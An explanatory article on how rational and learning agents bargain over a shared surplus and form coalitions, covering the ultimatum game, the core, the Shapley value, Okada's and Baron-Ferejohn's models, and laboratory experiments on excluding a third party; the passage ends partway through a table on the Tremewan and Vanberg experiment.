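# How learning agents bargain over a shared surplus and form coalitions

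## What do agents bargain over, and how do they learn to do it?

Bargaining is the process by which parties that can gain from working together settle who takes part and how to divide the gain. Suppose three delivery firms each have a software agent bargain for them. If all three pool their routes, they save 100 a year (in thousands of euros). Any two save 80 by pooling without the third, and a firm on its own saves nothing. The agents have to settle which firms join and how much each gets, and each answer depends on the other. A third firm joining a pair adds only 20, so the pair will want it only if it asks for less than that. Yet each firm is also a possible partner in two different pairs, which gives it some reason to ask for a lot.

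Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, has long been used to work out how agents that calculate perfectly would bargain. Learning agents instead develop their behaviour from the success of others, their own gains and losses, or records of what people did, and they are not guaranteed to reach the same result. The most important outcomes are how large the offers are and whether some agents strike a deal that leaves another with nothing.

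The surplus is the value that agents create together beyond what they would have without a deal, here 100. An agent's fallback payoff is what it receives if there is no deal, here zero for every firm. If one firm had to give up an outside contract worth 10 to join, its fallback payoff would be 10 and the surplus of the three-way deal would fall to 90. The proposer suggests a division of the surplus, and a responder accepts or rejects it. An offer is the share that the proposed division gives a responder, and the responder's acceptance threshold is the smallest offer it accepts.

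### One offer, one answer

The ultimatum game reduces bargaining to one offer and one response. The proposer offers a way to divide a sum, say 100 cents. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed amounts; if it rejects, both receive nothing. Both sides know these rules beforehand.

A responder that cares only about its own payoff accepts any positive offer, because it gets nothing if it refuses. A proposer that foresees this offers one cent and keeps 99. The theory also allows an offer of zero, which leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and refusing. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, because it starts from the last move and works back to the first. It leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every agent does the best it can from each point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

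Nash equilibrium is a looser requirement that allows far more outcomes. It requires only that no agent could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose the responder has an acceptance threshold of 40. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly 40, and the threshold then doesn't reduce the responder's payoff, since it never has to reject. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but they are not subgame perfect, because a responder that did face an offer of 30 would earn more by taking it. Backward induction therefore rules out the threshold as an empty threat. A learning process does not use backward induction, so whether such thresholds survive it depends on how the agents learn. People offer far more than a cent, as researchers have known since Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) tested the game in the laboratory in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum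 bargaining*.

In the Nash demand game, two agents simultaneously demand shares of a surplus. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get their fallback payoffs. Any pair of demands that exactly uses up the surplus is a Nash equilibrium, whether the split is 90/10 or 50/50, so the rules alone don't determine the division.

### Coalitions and what they are worth

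With three firms, a proposal has to name partners as well as amounts. A coalition is a set of agents that make a binding deal to create and divide value, and the grand coalition contains every agent. The coalition value is the total that a coalition can obtain. The characteristic function, usually written *v*, gives this value for every coalition. For the delivery firms, *v* is 0 for a single firm, 80 for any pair, and 100 for all three.

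Such a list rests on assumptions that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley addressed in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). He defines *v* as what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the outsiders do. A single number per coalition makes sense only if the members can transfer value freely among themselves, as with money. Threats can also make *v* too pessimistic. A firm left outside could threaten a price war that would wipe out the pair's 80, and *v* assumes that it would attack even if the price war would ruin that firm as well.

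The characteristic function leaves out who speaks first and what follows a refusal. The survey *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats this omission as the point of the approach, because predictions about bargaining can be very sensitive to such details and it is worth asking what one can conclude without them. Serrano presents the core as a prediction of what agents will settle on and the Shapley value as a recommendation of what they should get, though he acknowledges that this is a simplification.

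The core is the set of divisions from which no smaller coalition could profitably break away. In the notation of Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Payoff Machines*, a division that pays agent *i* the non-negative amount $p_i$ lies in the core if

$$\sum_{i \in N} p_i = v(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i \in C} p_i \ge v(C) \ \text{ for every coalition } C,$$

where *N* is the grand coalition. For the delivery firms, A and B must together get at least 80, and so must A and C, and B and C. Adding up the three conditions counts every firm twice, so twice the total must reach 240 and the total itself 120. The firms have only 100. The core is empty.

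An empty core means that whatever the three agree on, some pair could do better by leaving. If they split the total equally, each gets 33.3, but A and B can leave and take 40 each. C, left with nothing, can then offer A 45 and keep 35. B can outbid C in turn, and the bidding stops only when firms sign a contract. Had a pair been able to save just 60, the same addition would have required a total of 90, and no pair could have gained by leaving the equal split. For games with an empty core, Cornelisse and colleagues use the least core, the divisions that make the biggest gain from breaking away as small as possible. For the three firms this is the equal split, which any pair could still leave for a joint gain of 13.3.

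### The Shapley value

Imagine that the agents enter a room one at a time, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the value of those already inside. The Shapley value pays each agent the average of these amounts over all orders of entry:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right].$$

Here *n* is the number of agents, the sum runs over every order $\pi$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of agents that enter before agent *i*. Among the delivery firms, the first to enter adds 0, the second adds 80 and the third adds 20. Each firm is equally likely to be in each position, so its Shapley value is (0 + 80 + 20)/3, or about 33.3.

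Shapley proved in 1953 that his rule, now called the Shapley value, is the only one that meets four conditions. It divides the whole value of the grand coalition, treats interchangeable agents alike, gives nothing to an agent that adds nothing to any coalition, and, when two games are added together, gives each agent the sum of its payoffs in the two games. Serrano thinks the condition about adding games has the least ethical content and serves mainly to keep the mathematics simple. He points to a later proof by Peyton Young that replaces it with the idea that an agent's payoff should depend only on its own contributions.

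The rule is least obvious in voting. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) describes a parliament of 100 seats in which two large parties hold 49 each and a small party holds 2. A government needs 50 seats, which any two parties have together but none has alone, so a coalition is worth 1 if it contains at least two parties and 0 otherwise. A party adds value only when it brings a coalition from below 50 seats to 50 or more.

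| Order of entry | Seats after two entries | Party that completes the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Large 1, Large 2, Small | 98 | Large 2 |
| Large 1, Small, Large 2 | 51 | Small |
| Large 2, Large 1, Small | 98 | Large 1 |
| Large 2, Small, Large 1 | 51 | Small |
| Small, Large 1, Large 2 | 51 | Large 1 |
| Small, Large 2, Large 1 | 51 | Large 2 |

Each party completes the majority in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. These values would be the same if a majority required 51 seats. The small party's 2 seats are worth as much as 49 because any two parties can form a majority. In one of Serrano's parliaments, a party with 90 seats faces five parties with 2 each. The large party has a majority alone, so both the core and the Shapley value give it everything.

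When any two of three parties can govern and share the spoils, each party's Shapley value is a third of the spoils. This is an average, taken before anyone knows which government will form. Suppose that each of the three possible two-party governments is equally likely and splits the spoils evenly. Each party then gets half in two cases and nothing in the other, which averages to a third. Average payoffs can therefore match the Shapley value perfectly even if the agents exclude somebody every time, so a study of coalitions has to count exclusions separately.

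Even when the core is not empty, it does not protect agents against exclusion either. In Shapley's example of a glove market, a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. One trader owns a left glove, and two others own a right glove each. The only division in the core gives the whole dollar to the left-glove owner, because if either of the others received anything, the remaining two traders could exclude that trader and keep the share. The Shapley value instead gives the left-glove owner two thirds of the dollar and each of the others a sixth.

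These quantities are hard to compute for large groups. Three agents can enter in six different orders, but twenty can enter in more than two quintillion. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore train neural networks to estimate the divisions. The networks learn to predict the result of a formula, not to bargain.

What agents get depends on the rules they bargain under. Serrano describes a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that leads perfectly calculating agents to the Shapley value. In its simplest version, an agent picked at random proposes a division, and everyone must accept it. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with nothing and the others carry on. Suppose firm A proposes and B refuses. B and C then have 80 to divide, and one of them is picked at random to propose. That firm can take all 80, since the other could save nothing alone. Before the draw, each can therefore expect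 40, so A has to offer 40 to both and keeps 20. Each firm proposes one time in three, so on average it gets (20 + 40 + 40)/3, or 33.3, which is again its Shapley value. Proposing is a disadvantage here, whereas in the ultimatum game the proposer can keep nearly everything. If a proposer may instead choose a single partner, it will leave out the third firm when that firm's agreement would cost more than the 20 it adds.

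### Three ways of learning

The firms in that example reach 33.3 because they work out in advance what a refusal would lead to. Learning agents do not have to reason ahead like this. For Bachrach and colleagues, a key question is whether agents that learn under a particular negotiation protocol end up near the divisions that cooperative game theory predicts. The answer may well depend on how the agents learn.

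One way agents can learn to bargain is by copying successful peers. Each agent in a population plays the game with a fixed strategy, such as an offer to make as proposer and an acceptance threshold as responder. From time to time, an agent compares its earnings with another's and adopts the other's strategy, either whenever the other earns more or with a probability that rises with the difference in earnings. In a large population that mixes freely, the replicator equation describes the result: a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to the gap between its payoff and the population's average. Agents need to see what others earn, though they don't need to understand why a strategy succeeds. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) consider this requirement a weakness of the rule as a model of people, who often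 see what others do but not what they earn from it. They report that imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices in behavioural experiments.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from the rewards that one's own actions bring. In Q-learning, a common form of it, the agent keeps a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. Mostly it takes the action with the highest score, and now and then it tries one at random. After each round it updates the score of the action it took:

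$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\Pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

$\Pi$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a payoff one round later is worth now. For example, a proposer in the ultimatum game might have a score of 60 for "offer 20", with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 0. If the responder accepts, the proposer earns 80 and the score rises to 62. If the responder rejects, the score falls to 54. The responder may also be learning from its own rewards, in which case each agent is adjusting to a partner that keeps changing. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of scores with a neural network, or has the network choose actions directly, so it can be used when there are too many situations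 to list.

The remaining way is imitation, in which developers train a model to reproduce human behaviour or text. The model receives the record of a negotiation up to some point and predicts what the person did or wrote next, and training adjusts it until its predictions come close. Payoffs don't affect this training unless the developers select the examples by how well the people in them did.

Zheng and colleagues use "imitation learning" to mean copying successful peers, and contrast it with reinforcement learning. Machine-learning engineers usually use the same phrase to mean training on human demonstrations. The difference matters for bargaining. Suppose many people reject low offers even when accepting would leave them better off. A model trained on their behaviour will pick up the habit because it is common. In a population that copies its highest earners, the habit tends to become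 less common unless it brings gains that make up for the rejected offers.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to imitate people by predicting vast amounts of human-written text. Developers then usually train them further by reinforcement learning. When a language-model agent offers an even split, the offer may come from the human text, the later rewards or its instructions, and an observer can't tell which from the offer alone.

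## When would fully rational bargainers leave a third party out?

Fully rational agents provide a benchmark for agents that learn. In the ultimatum game, a rational proposer offers a cent and a rational responder accepts it, because a refusal would end the game and leave both with nothing. In most bargaining, however, a responder can refuse and bargain again, so the proposer has to offer at least as much as waiting is worth to the responder. With three agents, the proposer has to offer each partner at least this amount to get its agreement. A proposer that can choose its partners compares this amount with what each partner adds to the surplus.

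### Patience as bargaining power

The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two agents that take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, here set at 1. If one refuses, it makes the next offer. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the two agents' discount factors. Let $x_1$ be what agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and $x_2$ what agent 2 keeps when it proposes. By refusing, agent 2 would get $x_2$ a round later, which is worth $\delta_2 x_2$ to it now. It accepts any offer of at least that much, and agent 1 offers exactly that. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed:

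$$x_1 = 1 - \delta_2 x_2, \qquad x_2 = 1 - \delta_1 x_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_1 = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

If both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.53 and offers 0.47, and as both approach 1, the split approaches half each. Being more patient matters far more than proposing first. When agent 1 proposes, it keeps 0.71 if its discount factor is 0.9 and agent 2's is 0.8, but only 0.36 if the two factors are swapped.

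Rubinstein also considered agents that pay a fixed cost for every round of bargaining. If the agent that proposes first has the lower cost, it gets the entire surplus, however small the difference. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other agent's cost for one round.

### The price of consent and the value of a third agent

*A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers* (Okada, 1996) extended bargaining of this kind to any number of agents that may form coalitions. In each round, a random draw picks the proposer, with equal probability for each agent. The proposer names a coalition that includes itself and a division of that coalition's value. The other members then accept or refuse in turn. If all accept, the deal binds them, and with three agents the game ends and anyone outside the coalition gets nothing. If one refuses, a new draw picks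 the next proposer, and payoffs are multiplied by the discount factor $\delta$, which is the same for everyone.

*The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games* (Okada, 2012) studies stationary equilibria, in which agents' actions don't depend on earlier rounds. In these equilibria, agents reach a deal in the first round, and the proposer offers each partner exactly $\delta$ times the payoff that the partner could expect from a new round. This is the least the partner would accept, so offering more would needlessly reduce the proposer's own payoff.

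Now let all three agents together be worth 1, any pair be worth *v*, and a single agent be worth nothing. Call the price of a responder's consent *a*. A proposer that includes everyone pays it twice and keeps $1 - 2a$. A proposer that picks one partner pays it once and keeps $v - a$. Leaving the third agent out pays when

$$v - a > 1 - 2a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad a > 1 - v.$$

The right-hand side, $1 - v$, is what the third agent adds to a pair. The proposer therefore leaves out a third party that demands more than it adds. This holds whatever the reason for the demand, as long as the proposer knows the demand and maximizes its own share. Suppose that *v* is 0.8. If each responder accepts 0.10, the proposer keeps 0.80 by including both and 0.70 by including one, so it includes both. If each insists on 0.40, the proposer keeps 0.20 by including both and 0.40 by including one, so it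 leaves one out with nothing. Responders that demand more therefore risk exclusion, even though each would gain from a larger share if it were sure to be included.

### Solving the three-agent game

When agents are fully rational, the price depends on what they expect to get from another round of bargaining, which in turn depends on the price. The solution is a price that results when agents expect that same price in the next round. The calculations below use a discount factor of 0.9.

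Suppose every proposer includes everyone. The agents then share 1 in every deal, and because the three are alike, each expects a third before the draw. The proposer must offer each of the other two 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.30, and so keeps 0.40. Proposers will keep including the third agent as long as it adds at least 0.30, which means *v* is no more than 0.70. For any discount factor $\delta$, the upper limit on *v* is $(3-\delta)/3$.

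Suppose instead that every proposer picks a single partner. The agents then share only *v*, and each expects *v*/3. To include the third agent, a proposer would have to offer it 0.9 × *v*/3, or 0.3*v*. Leaving it out is worthwhile as long as that share is at least $1 - v$, the surplus it would add. This requires *v* to be at least 1/1.3, or about 0.77. In general, *v* must be at least $3/(3+\delta)$.

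Between 0.70 and 0.77 neither pattern can last. Take *v* = 0.75, where the third agent adds 0.25. If everyone expected to take part, consent would cost 0.30 and proposers would start leaving somebody out. If everyone expected pairs, it would cost 0.225 and proposers would start bringing the third agent back in. In equilibrium, proposers include everyone with some probability *q*, which brings the price to exactly $1 - v$ and leaves them indifferent. Each agent must then expect $(1-v)/\delta$ from a round. The three expectations together have to equal the average value of the coalitions that form, $v + q(1-v)$, and this gives

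$$q = \frac{3}{\delta} - \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

At *v* = 0.75, *q* is one third. The formula gives *q* = 1 at *v* = 0.70 and *q* = 0 at the upper limit, so it matches the other two cases at those boundaries.

| Value of a pair, *v* | Price of consent, *a* | Third agent adds, 1 − *v* | Proposer keeps with all three, 1 − 2*a* | Proposer keeps with a pair, *v* − *a* | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
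| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | All three |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | All three in a third of cases, otherwise a pair |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.56 | A pair |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | A pair |

In each case, the share a responder accepts is nine tenths of what an agent expects to get before roles are assigned. At *v* = 0.5, an agent gets 0.40 if it proposes, which happens one time in three, and 0.30 if it responds. It expects (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30)/3, or 0.333, and nine tenths of that is 0.30. At *v* = 0.8, an agent is equally likely to propose and get 0.56, to be the chosen partner and get 0.24, or to be left out and get nothing. It expects (0.56 + 0.24 + 0)/3, or 0.267, and nine tenths of that is 0.24. At *v* = 1, the same calculation gives (0.70 + 0.30 + 0)/3, or 0.333, so a responder accepts 0.30.

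The three delivery firms, which save 100 together and 80 in any pair, are the case *v* = 0.8. Under Okada's rules, the firm that proposes keeps 56, its partner gets 24, the third firm gets nothing, and 20 of the possible savings is lost. Each firm can expect 26.7 on average under these rules, compared with 33.3 under Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, which requires every firm to agree.

It seems odd that three rational firms would leave 20 unclaimed. *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining* (Okada, 2000) examines this puzzle using pairs worth 0.9 and agents that lose little by waiting. The proposer keeps 0.60, its partner gets 0.30, and the third agent gets nothing. Dividing the full surplus of 1 into 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 would leave all three better off. But the third agent would refuse 0.04 because it can expect 0.30 from another round, and its refusal would cut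 the proposer's expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.30. The third agent would accept 0.04 once the pair has signed, but the game ends at that point.

More productive pairs can also lower every agent's expected payoff. As *v* rises from 0.70 to 0.77, the payoff falls from 0.33 to 0.26, because proposers more often leave out the third agent and lose its contribution. Above 0.77 they always leave it out, and the payoff rises with *v* because less is lost. The offer to a partner also falls, from 0.30 to 0.23, and then rises back to 0.30 at *v* = 1.

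Impatient agents make smaller offers, but they also leave somebody out less often. With a discount factor of 0.5, a proposer who includes everyone has to offer the other two agents only 0.17 each, and proposers include everyone up to *v* = 0.83. At *v* = 0.8, all three agents therefore get a share, but the proposer keeps 0.67. At the same *v* with a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gives one agent 0.24 and the other nothing. Impatient agents would score higher in a study that recorded only how often agents reach a three-way deal, despite their smaller offers.

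### Majorities and the rules of procedure

When *v* is 1, a third agent adds nothing, so the other two do better without it if it would require any positive share. Okada's 2012 classification doesn't cover this case, because it requires the grand coalition to be worth strictly more than any smaller one. The case arises when a legislature divides a fixed budget by majority vote, which *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) modelled. A randomly drawn member proposes a division, and the others vote on it without amending it. If it fails, the legislature tries again in a later session, with a new draw.

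In a legislature with an odd number *n* of members, the proposer needs the votes of $(n-1)/2$ others. In the stationary equilibrium it offers each of them $\delta/n$ and keeps

$$1 - \frac{\delta(n-1)}{2n}.$$

With three members and a discount factor of 0.9, this gives the 0.30 and 0.70 in the table. With 101 members, the proposer offers just under 0.01 to each of 50 others, gives the remaining 50 nothing, and keeps 0.55. The proposer keeps more than half even in a very large legislature, because the share it must offer for each vote shrinks as the number of votes it needs grows.

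A slightly stronger position can hurt a member because others must offer it more for its vote. Suppose that the legislature has only two sessions. Whoever proposes in the second can take the whole budget, so in the first a member needs a share of at least $\delta$ times its chance of proposing in the second to vote yes. If $\delta = 0.9$ and three members have chances of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the first member needs 0.306 and the others need 0.297, so nobody chooses the first member as a partner. It can expect only 0.24 of the budget, while each of the others can expect 0.38. This could not last in a game without a final session, because the first member's poor prospects would lead it to accept less.

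Whether rational bargainers leave anyone out depends heavily on the assumption that agents ignore the past. According to the course notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), without that assumption a legislature of five or more sufficiently patient members can sustain any division, including an equal one. With five members, any discount factor between 0.875 and 1 is high enough. If a member proposes a different division, a majority votes it down and the next proposer punishes that member by giving them nothing. Baron and Ferejohn set such equilibria aside on the practical ground that newly elected members may not know who did what in earlier sessions, but software agents with a record of every past round could know.

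Baron and Ferejohn also considered an open rule, under which another randomly chosen member may either call a vote or propose an amendment. A proposer then has reason to offer shares to more members than a majority requires, because a member left out might get the chance to amend. They predicted larger coalitions and more equal divisions under this rule, but also possible delays. Britz and Gersbach, in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, analysed a different class of stationary equilibria under the open rule and found longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

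The outcome also depends on who proposes after a refusal. *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers* (Kawamori, 2006) treats Okada's random draw as one extreme and a model by Chatterjee and colleagues (1993) as the other. In the Chatterjee model, the agent that refuses makes the next proposal, as in Rubinstein's game, so a responder can hold out for $\delta$ times what a proposer keeps. For a pair worth 0.8, a proposer that keeps *x* has to offer 0.9*x*, so *x* is 0.8/1.9, or 0.42, and the partner gets 0.38 instead of 0.24. Because each partner must be given more, proposers also have slightly more reason to leave the third agent out, and they start doing so at a *v* of about 0.68 rather than 0.70.

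### When no division is stable

The exclusion inequality describes one proposer's choice under particular rules. The core depends only on what each coalition is worth. For the delivery firms it is empty, because the three pair values add up to more than twice the total. With a total of 1 and pairs worth *v*, a division can lie in the core only if

$$2 \ge 3v, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v \le \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

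When *v* exceeds two thirds, the core is empty, and only a binding contract can keep the agents from regrouping. Rational agents still sign one in the first round of Okada's game, so an empty core does not lead to endless bargaining there. The proposer is chosen at random, and in the symmetric game nothing about the agents determines who is left out.

With a discount factor of 0.9, proposers always include everyone up to *v* = 0.70, slightly above two thirds, the value beyond which the core is empty. At *v* = 0.68, the two responders accept 0.60 between them even though they could have 0.68 as a pair, because a responder that refuses must wait a round and cannot be sure of proposing or being chosen. As agents become more patient, the highest *v* at which proposers always include everyone falls towards two thirds. In the limit, only pairs form once *v* exceeds three quarters.

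Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, give an example in which the third party has no good alternative. Three delivery firms save 0.88 together. Firms 1 and 2 save 0.76 as a pair, firms 1 and 3 save 0.24, and firms 2 and 3 save 0.01. An equal three-way split gives each firm 0.29, but firms 1 and 2 could get 0.38 each by working as a pair. Mak and colleagues conclude that firms 1 and 2 would be rational to pair up without firm 3.

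That comparison rules out an equal split among all three, but not every three-way deal. The pair values add up to 1.01, well below twice the grand coalition's value of 0.88, so the core is not empty. Firm 3 adds 0.12 and can't hold out for more because its alternative pairs are weak, which makes it worth including. By the formulas in Okada's 2012 classification, very patient firms almost always form the grand coalition, with 0.38 each for firms 1 and 2 and 0.12 for firm 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, all three take part about 81% of the time, and firms 1 and 2 leave firm 3 out otherwise. In the symmetric game with *v* = 0.8, by contrast, every agent is a valuable partner for two others, so none will settle for what it adds to the remaining pair.

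Okada (2011), in *Coalitional bargaining games with random proposers*, found a similar pattern in wage bargaining between one employer and several workers. Some workers who want a job may not get one, but all are employed once the agents become patient enough.

### Known values, binding deals, no mistakes

All these results assume that every agent knows what each coalition is worth and how patient the others are. Real delivery firms would struggle to work out even the values, because calculating the saving for one coalition means solving a difficult route-planning problem, and the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of firms. Mak and colleagues report that methods that need every coalition's value become impractical beyond six carriers. If agents don't know how patient the others are, they may refuse offers to show that they are willing to wait, so agreement can take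 several rounds. *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining*, a survey by Eraslan and Evdokimov (2019), covers later models that change other assumptions, such as those with an uncertain surplus, unequal voting weights, or talk before the vote.

Okada's game also makes the first deal final. In the 2000 paper, Okada instead lets agents renegotiate, with the existing deal in force until everyone involved agrees to a better one. The grand coalition then always forms in the end, because a pair has no reason to leave the third agent's contribution unused. But patient proposers have a reason to sign with one partner first, even at values of *v* where they would otherwise have included everyone from the start. If two delivery firms have already secured their 80, they bargain with the third only over the remaining 20, so the third firm joins but can expect only a third of that, or 6.7.

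Finally, the agents care only about their own payoffs and never make mistakes. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) reports an experiment in which people often refused the small shares that Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts. Proposers that are unsure what others will accept have reason to be generous, because offering slightly too little loses them much more than offering slightly too much. At *v* = 0.8, a proposer that offers 0.25 instead of 0.24 loses 0.01. If it offers 0.23, its partner refuses, and the proposer gets another round worth 0.24 to it instead of the 0.56 it would have kept by offering 0.24.

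Mistakes by responders can lead a proposer to leave out a third party, because a three-way deal needs two acceptances and a two-way deal needs only one. At *v* = 0.70, a proposer keeps 0.40 whether it includes one partner or two. Suppose that each responder mistakenly refuses an acceptable offer one time in ten, that each must still be offered 0.30 to accept, and that another round is still worth 0.30 to the proposer. An offer to one partner succeeds 90% of the time and is worth 0.39 to the proposer on average, while an offer to both succeeds 81% of the time and is worth 0.38.

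## How do people split money in these games, and does an AI label change it?

People who play these games for money offer far more than a rational proposer would and refuse offers that a rational responder would accept. *Evolution of Fairness and Group Formation in Multi-Player Ultimatum Games* (Nishimura, Okada and Shirata, 2015) summarizes the two-player ultimatum experiments that followed the first one by Guth and colleagues in 1982. Proposers typically offer 40 to 50% of the sum, and most responders reject offers below 20%.

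Offers also depend somewhat on where people play. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) ran the game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Offers were higher in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana than in Tokyo, and lowest in Jerusalem. They also ran a market game in all four cities and found no differences, so they doubted that language, currency or the experimenters explained the gap in offers.

A proposer who cares only about money may still have good reason to offer nearly half. Suppose that 60% of responders refuse an offer of 15 out of 100 and nobody refuses 45. The low offer leaves the proposer with 85 only 40% of the time, an average of 34, while the high offer always leaves 55. Generous offers are therefore weak evidence that proposers care about fairness. Refusals are better evidence that responders do, because a responder in a one-off game can't make any money by refusing.

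### When fair demands push someone out

Okada and Riedl (1999), in *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, added a third player. All three players could divide 3,000 points. A pair could divide 2,800, 2,500 or 2,100, depending on the version of the game, so choosing a pair wasted between 6.7% and 30% of the value. The proposer picked one or both of the other players and suggested a division. If anyone picked refused, the game ended and nobody got anything. A player the proposer did not pick always got nothing.

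Rational players would never form a pair under these rules. The proposer would include both responders and keep almost all of the 3,000, because it could give them next to nothing, as in the two-player ultimatum game. In the experiment, a huge majority of proposers chose a pair. Between a sixth and almost a third of the participants were excluded. The maximum is a third, reached when every group forms a pair.

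Nishimura and colleagues report results for each value of a pair, including a later version in which a pair had only 1,200 points to divide. The table gives values and offers as shares of the full 3,000 points. The average offers in the first two rows were made to a single partner, and those in the last two rows are what each of two partners would get.

| Value of a pair | Third player adds | Proposers choosing a pair | Average offer to each partner |
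|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.07 | 82.5% | 0.31 |
| 0.83 | 0.17 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 3% | 0.25 |

The exclusion inequality accounts for this pattern well. A proposer gains by dropping the third player when winning that player's consent takes a larger offer than the player adds to the surplus. When a pair could split 0.83, the third player added only 0.17 but required an offer of about 0.33. A proposer who made the average offer to one partner kept 0.51, but would have kept only 0.35 after making it to both other players. When a pair could split only 0.40, two offers of 0.25 left the proposer 0.50, whereas forming a pair would have left 0.15.

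When a pair was worth 0.70, the choice between a pair and the full group was close. The third player added 0.30, which is more than the average offer of 0.23 but less than the 0.33 that a proposer had to offer to be almost sure of acceptance. So only cautious proposers had a reason to choose a pair. The 32.5% comes from the first round and may understate how common pairs were. Okada and Riedl put the losses from proposers' choices at up to 20% of the value. A loss that large was possible only in the version where a pair wastes 30%, and only if about two thirds of proposers chose a pair.

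Okada and Riedl attribute the exclusion to negative reciprocity, the readiness to punish unfair treatment even at a cost to oneself. Selfish proposers expect this punishment, so they exclude someone to avoid paying two people enough to prevent it. Because there is no next round to wait for, the amount a proposer must offer to win consent depends entirely on what responders consider acceptable.

Lower demands would have kept the third player in the deal, though on poor terms. If everyone had accepted 0.05 when a pair was worth 0.93, the proposer would have kept 0.90 by including both responders and 0.88 by including only one. All three would then have shared in the deal, with 2,700 points for the proposer and 150 for each responder. When responders held out for about 0.31, one got a decent share and the other got nothing. A high standard of fairness therefore helps one responder and hurts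 the other, and neither knows beforehand which one they will be.

Responders mostly judged fairness by their own share, and those chosen as partners did not punish a proposer for leaving the other responder out. Okada and Riedl compared Austria and Japan in *When Culture does not matter* and found no significant difference in the choice of coalition, the offers or the responses. In the 2005 journal version of the main study, they report that some formal models of social preferences, in which people care about others' payoffs or intentions as well as their own money, fit the results surprisingly well.

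People often exclude a third player even when a refusal doesn't end the game. In *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021), players could make counter-offers after a refusal. All three together could divide 300 points, and any pair could divide 260. Pairs made up 78% of the deals. Three-way deals were more common than pairs in the first round, but pairs were in the majority from the second round onwards, and their share kept growing. Pairs most often split the points equally, 130 each. Very patient rational agents under Okada's rules would also form pairs at these values, but the proposer's partner would get only about 87.

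Responders turned down 22% of opening proposals for a pair and 38% of those for all three players. Most of this difference could arise because a three-way proposal needs two acceptances instead of one. If each responder independently refuses 22% of the time, at least one of the two will refuse 39% of the time.

In another version, Funaki and colleagues gave every player 100 extra points regardless of the outcome, so a player outside the deal got 100 instead of nothing. The surplus was the same, and agents who care only about money would behave the same way. Yet the share of deals made by pairs rose to 95%. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people feel less guilty about dropping someone who still gets something. If so, people care somewhat about the outsider, but not enough to stop most of them from forming pairs. Responders in this version also refused 65% of opening three-way proposals.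 The need for two acceptances would explain a refusal rate of only 31%, so many responders may have been holding out for a place in a pair.

### Deals that last only seconds

In these experiments the first accepted deal was final, but in *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015) players could abandon a deal after reaching it. The 72 participants in Vienna played 20 games in groups of three, with new groups for each game. A screen showed a triangle of circles, each standing for one division of 12 points. Whenever at least two players had selected the same circle at the end of a second, the group received that division for that second. Players could change their selection at any time. The game continued until the group had collected payments for 30 seconds, so players lost no money by taking longer to agree.

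Any two of the three players can claim all 12 points, so the core is empty, meaning that for every division, some pair could each get more by making a different deal. The player left out of a 6–6 split can offer one of the others 7 and keep 5, and any two players can leave an equal three-way split to get 6 each instead of 4.

| Division | Share of time, games 1–10 | Share of time, games 11–20 | Average duration, games 11–20 |
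|---|---|---|---|
| 4–4–4 | 21% | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| 6–6–0 | 21% | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Uneven, two players | 25% | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Uneven, three players | 33% | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

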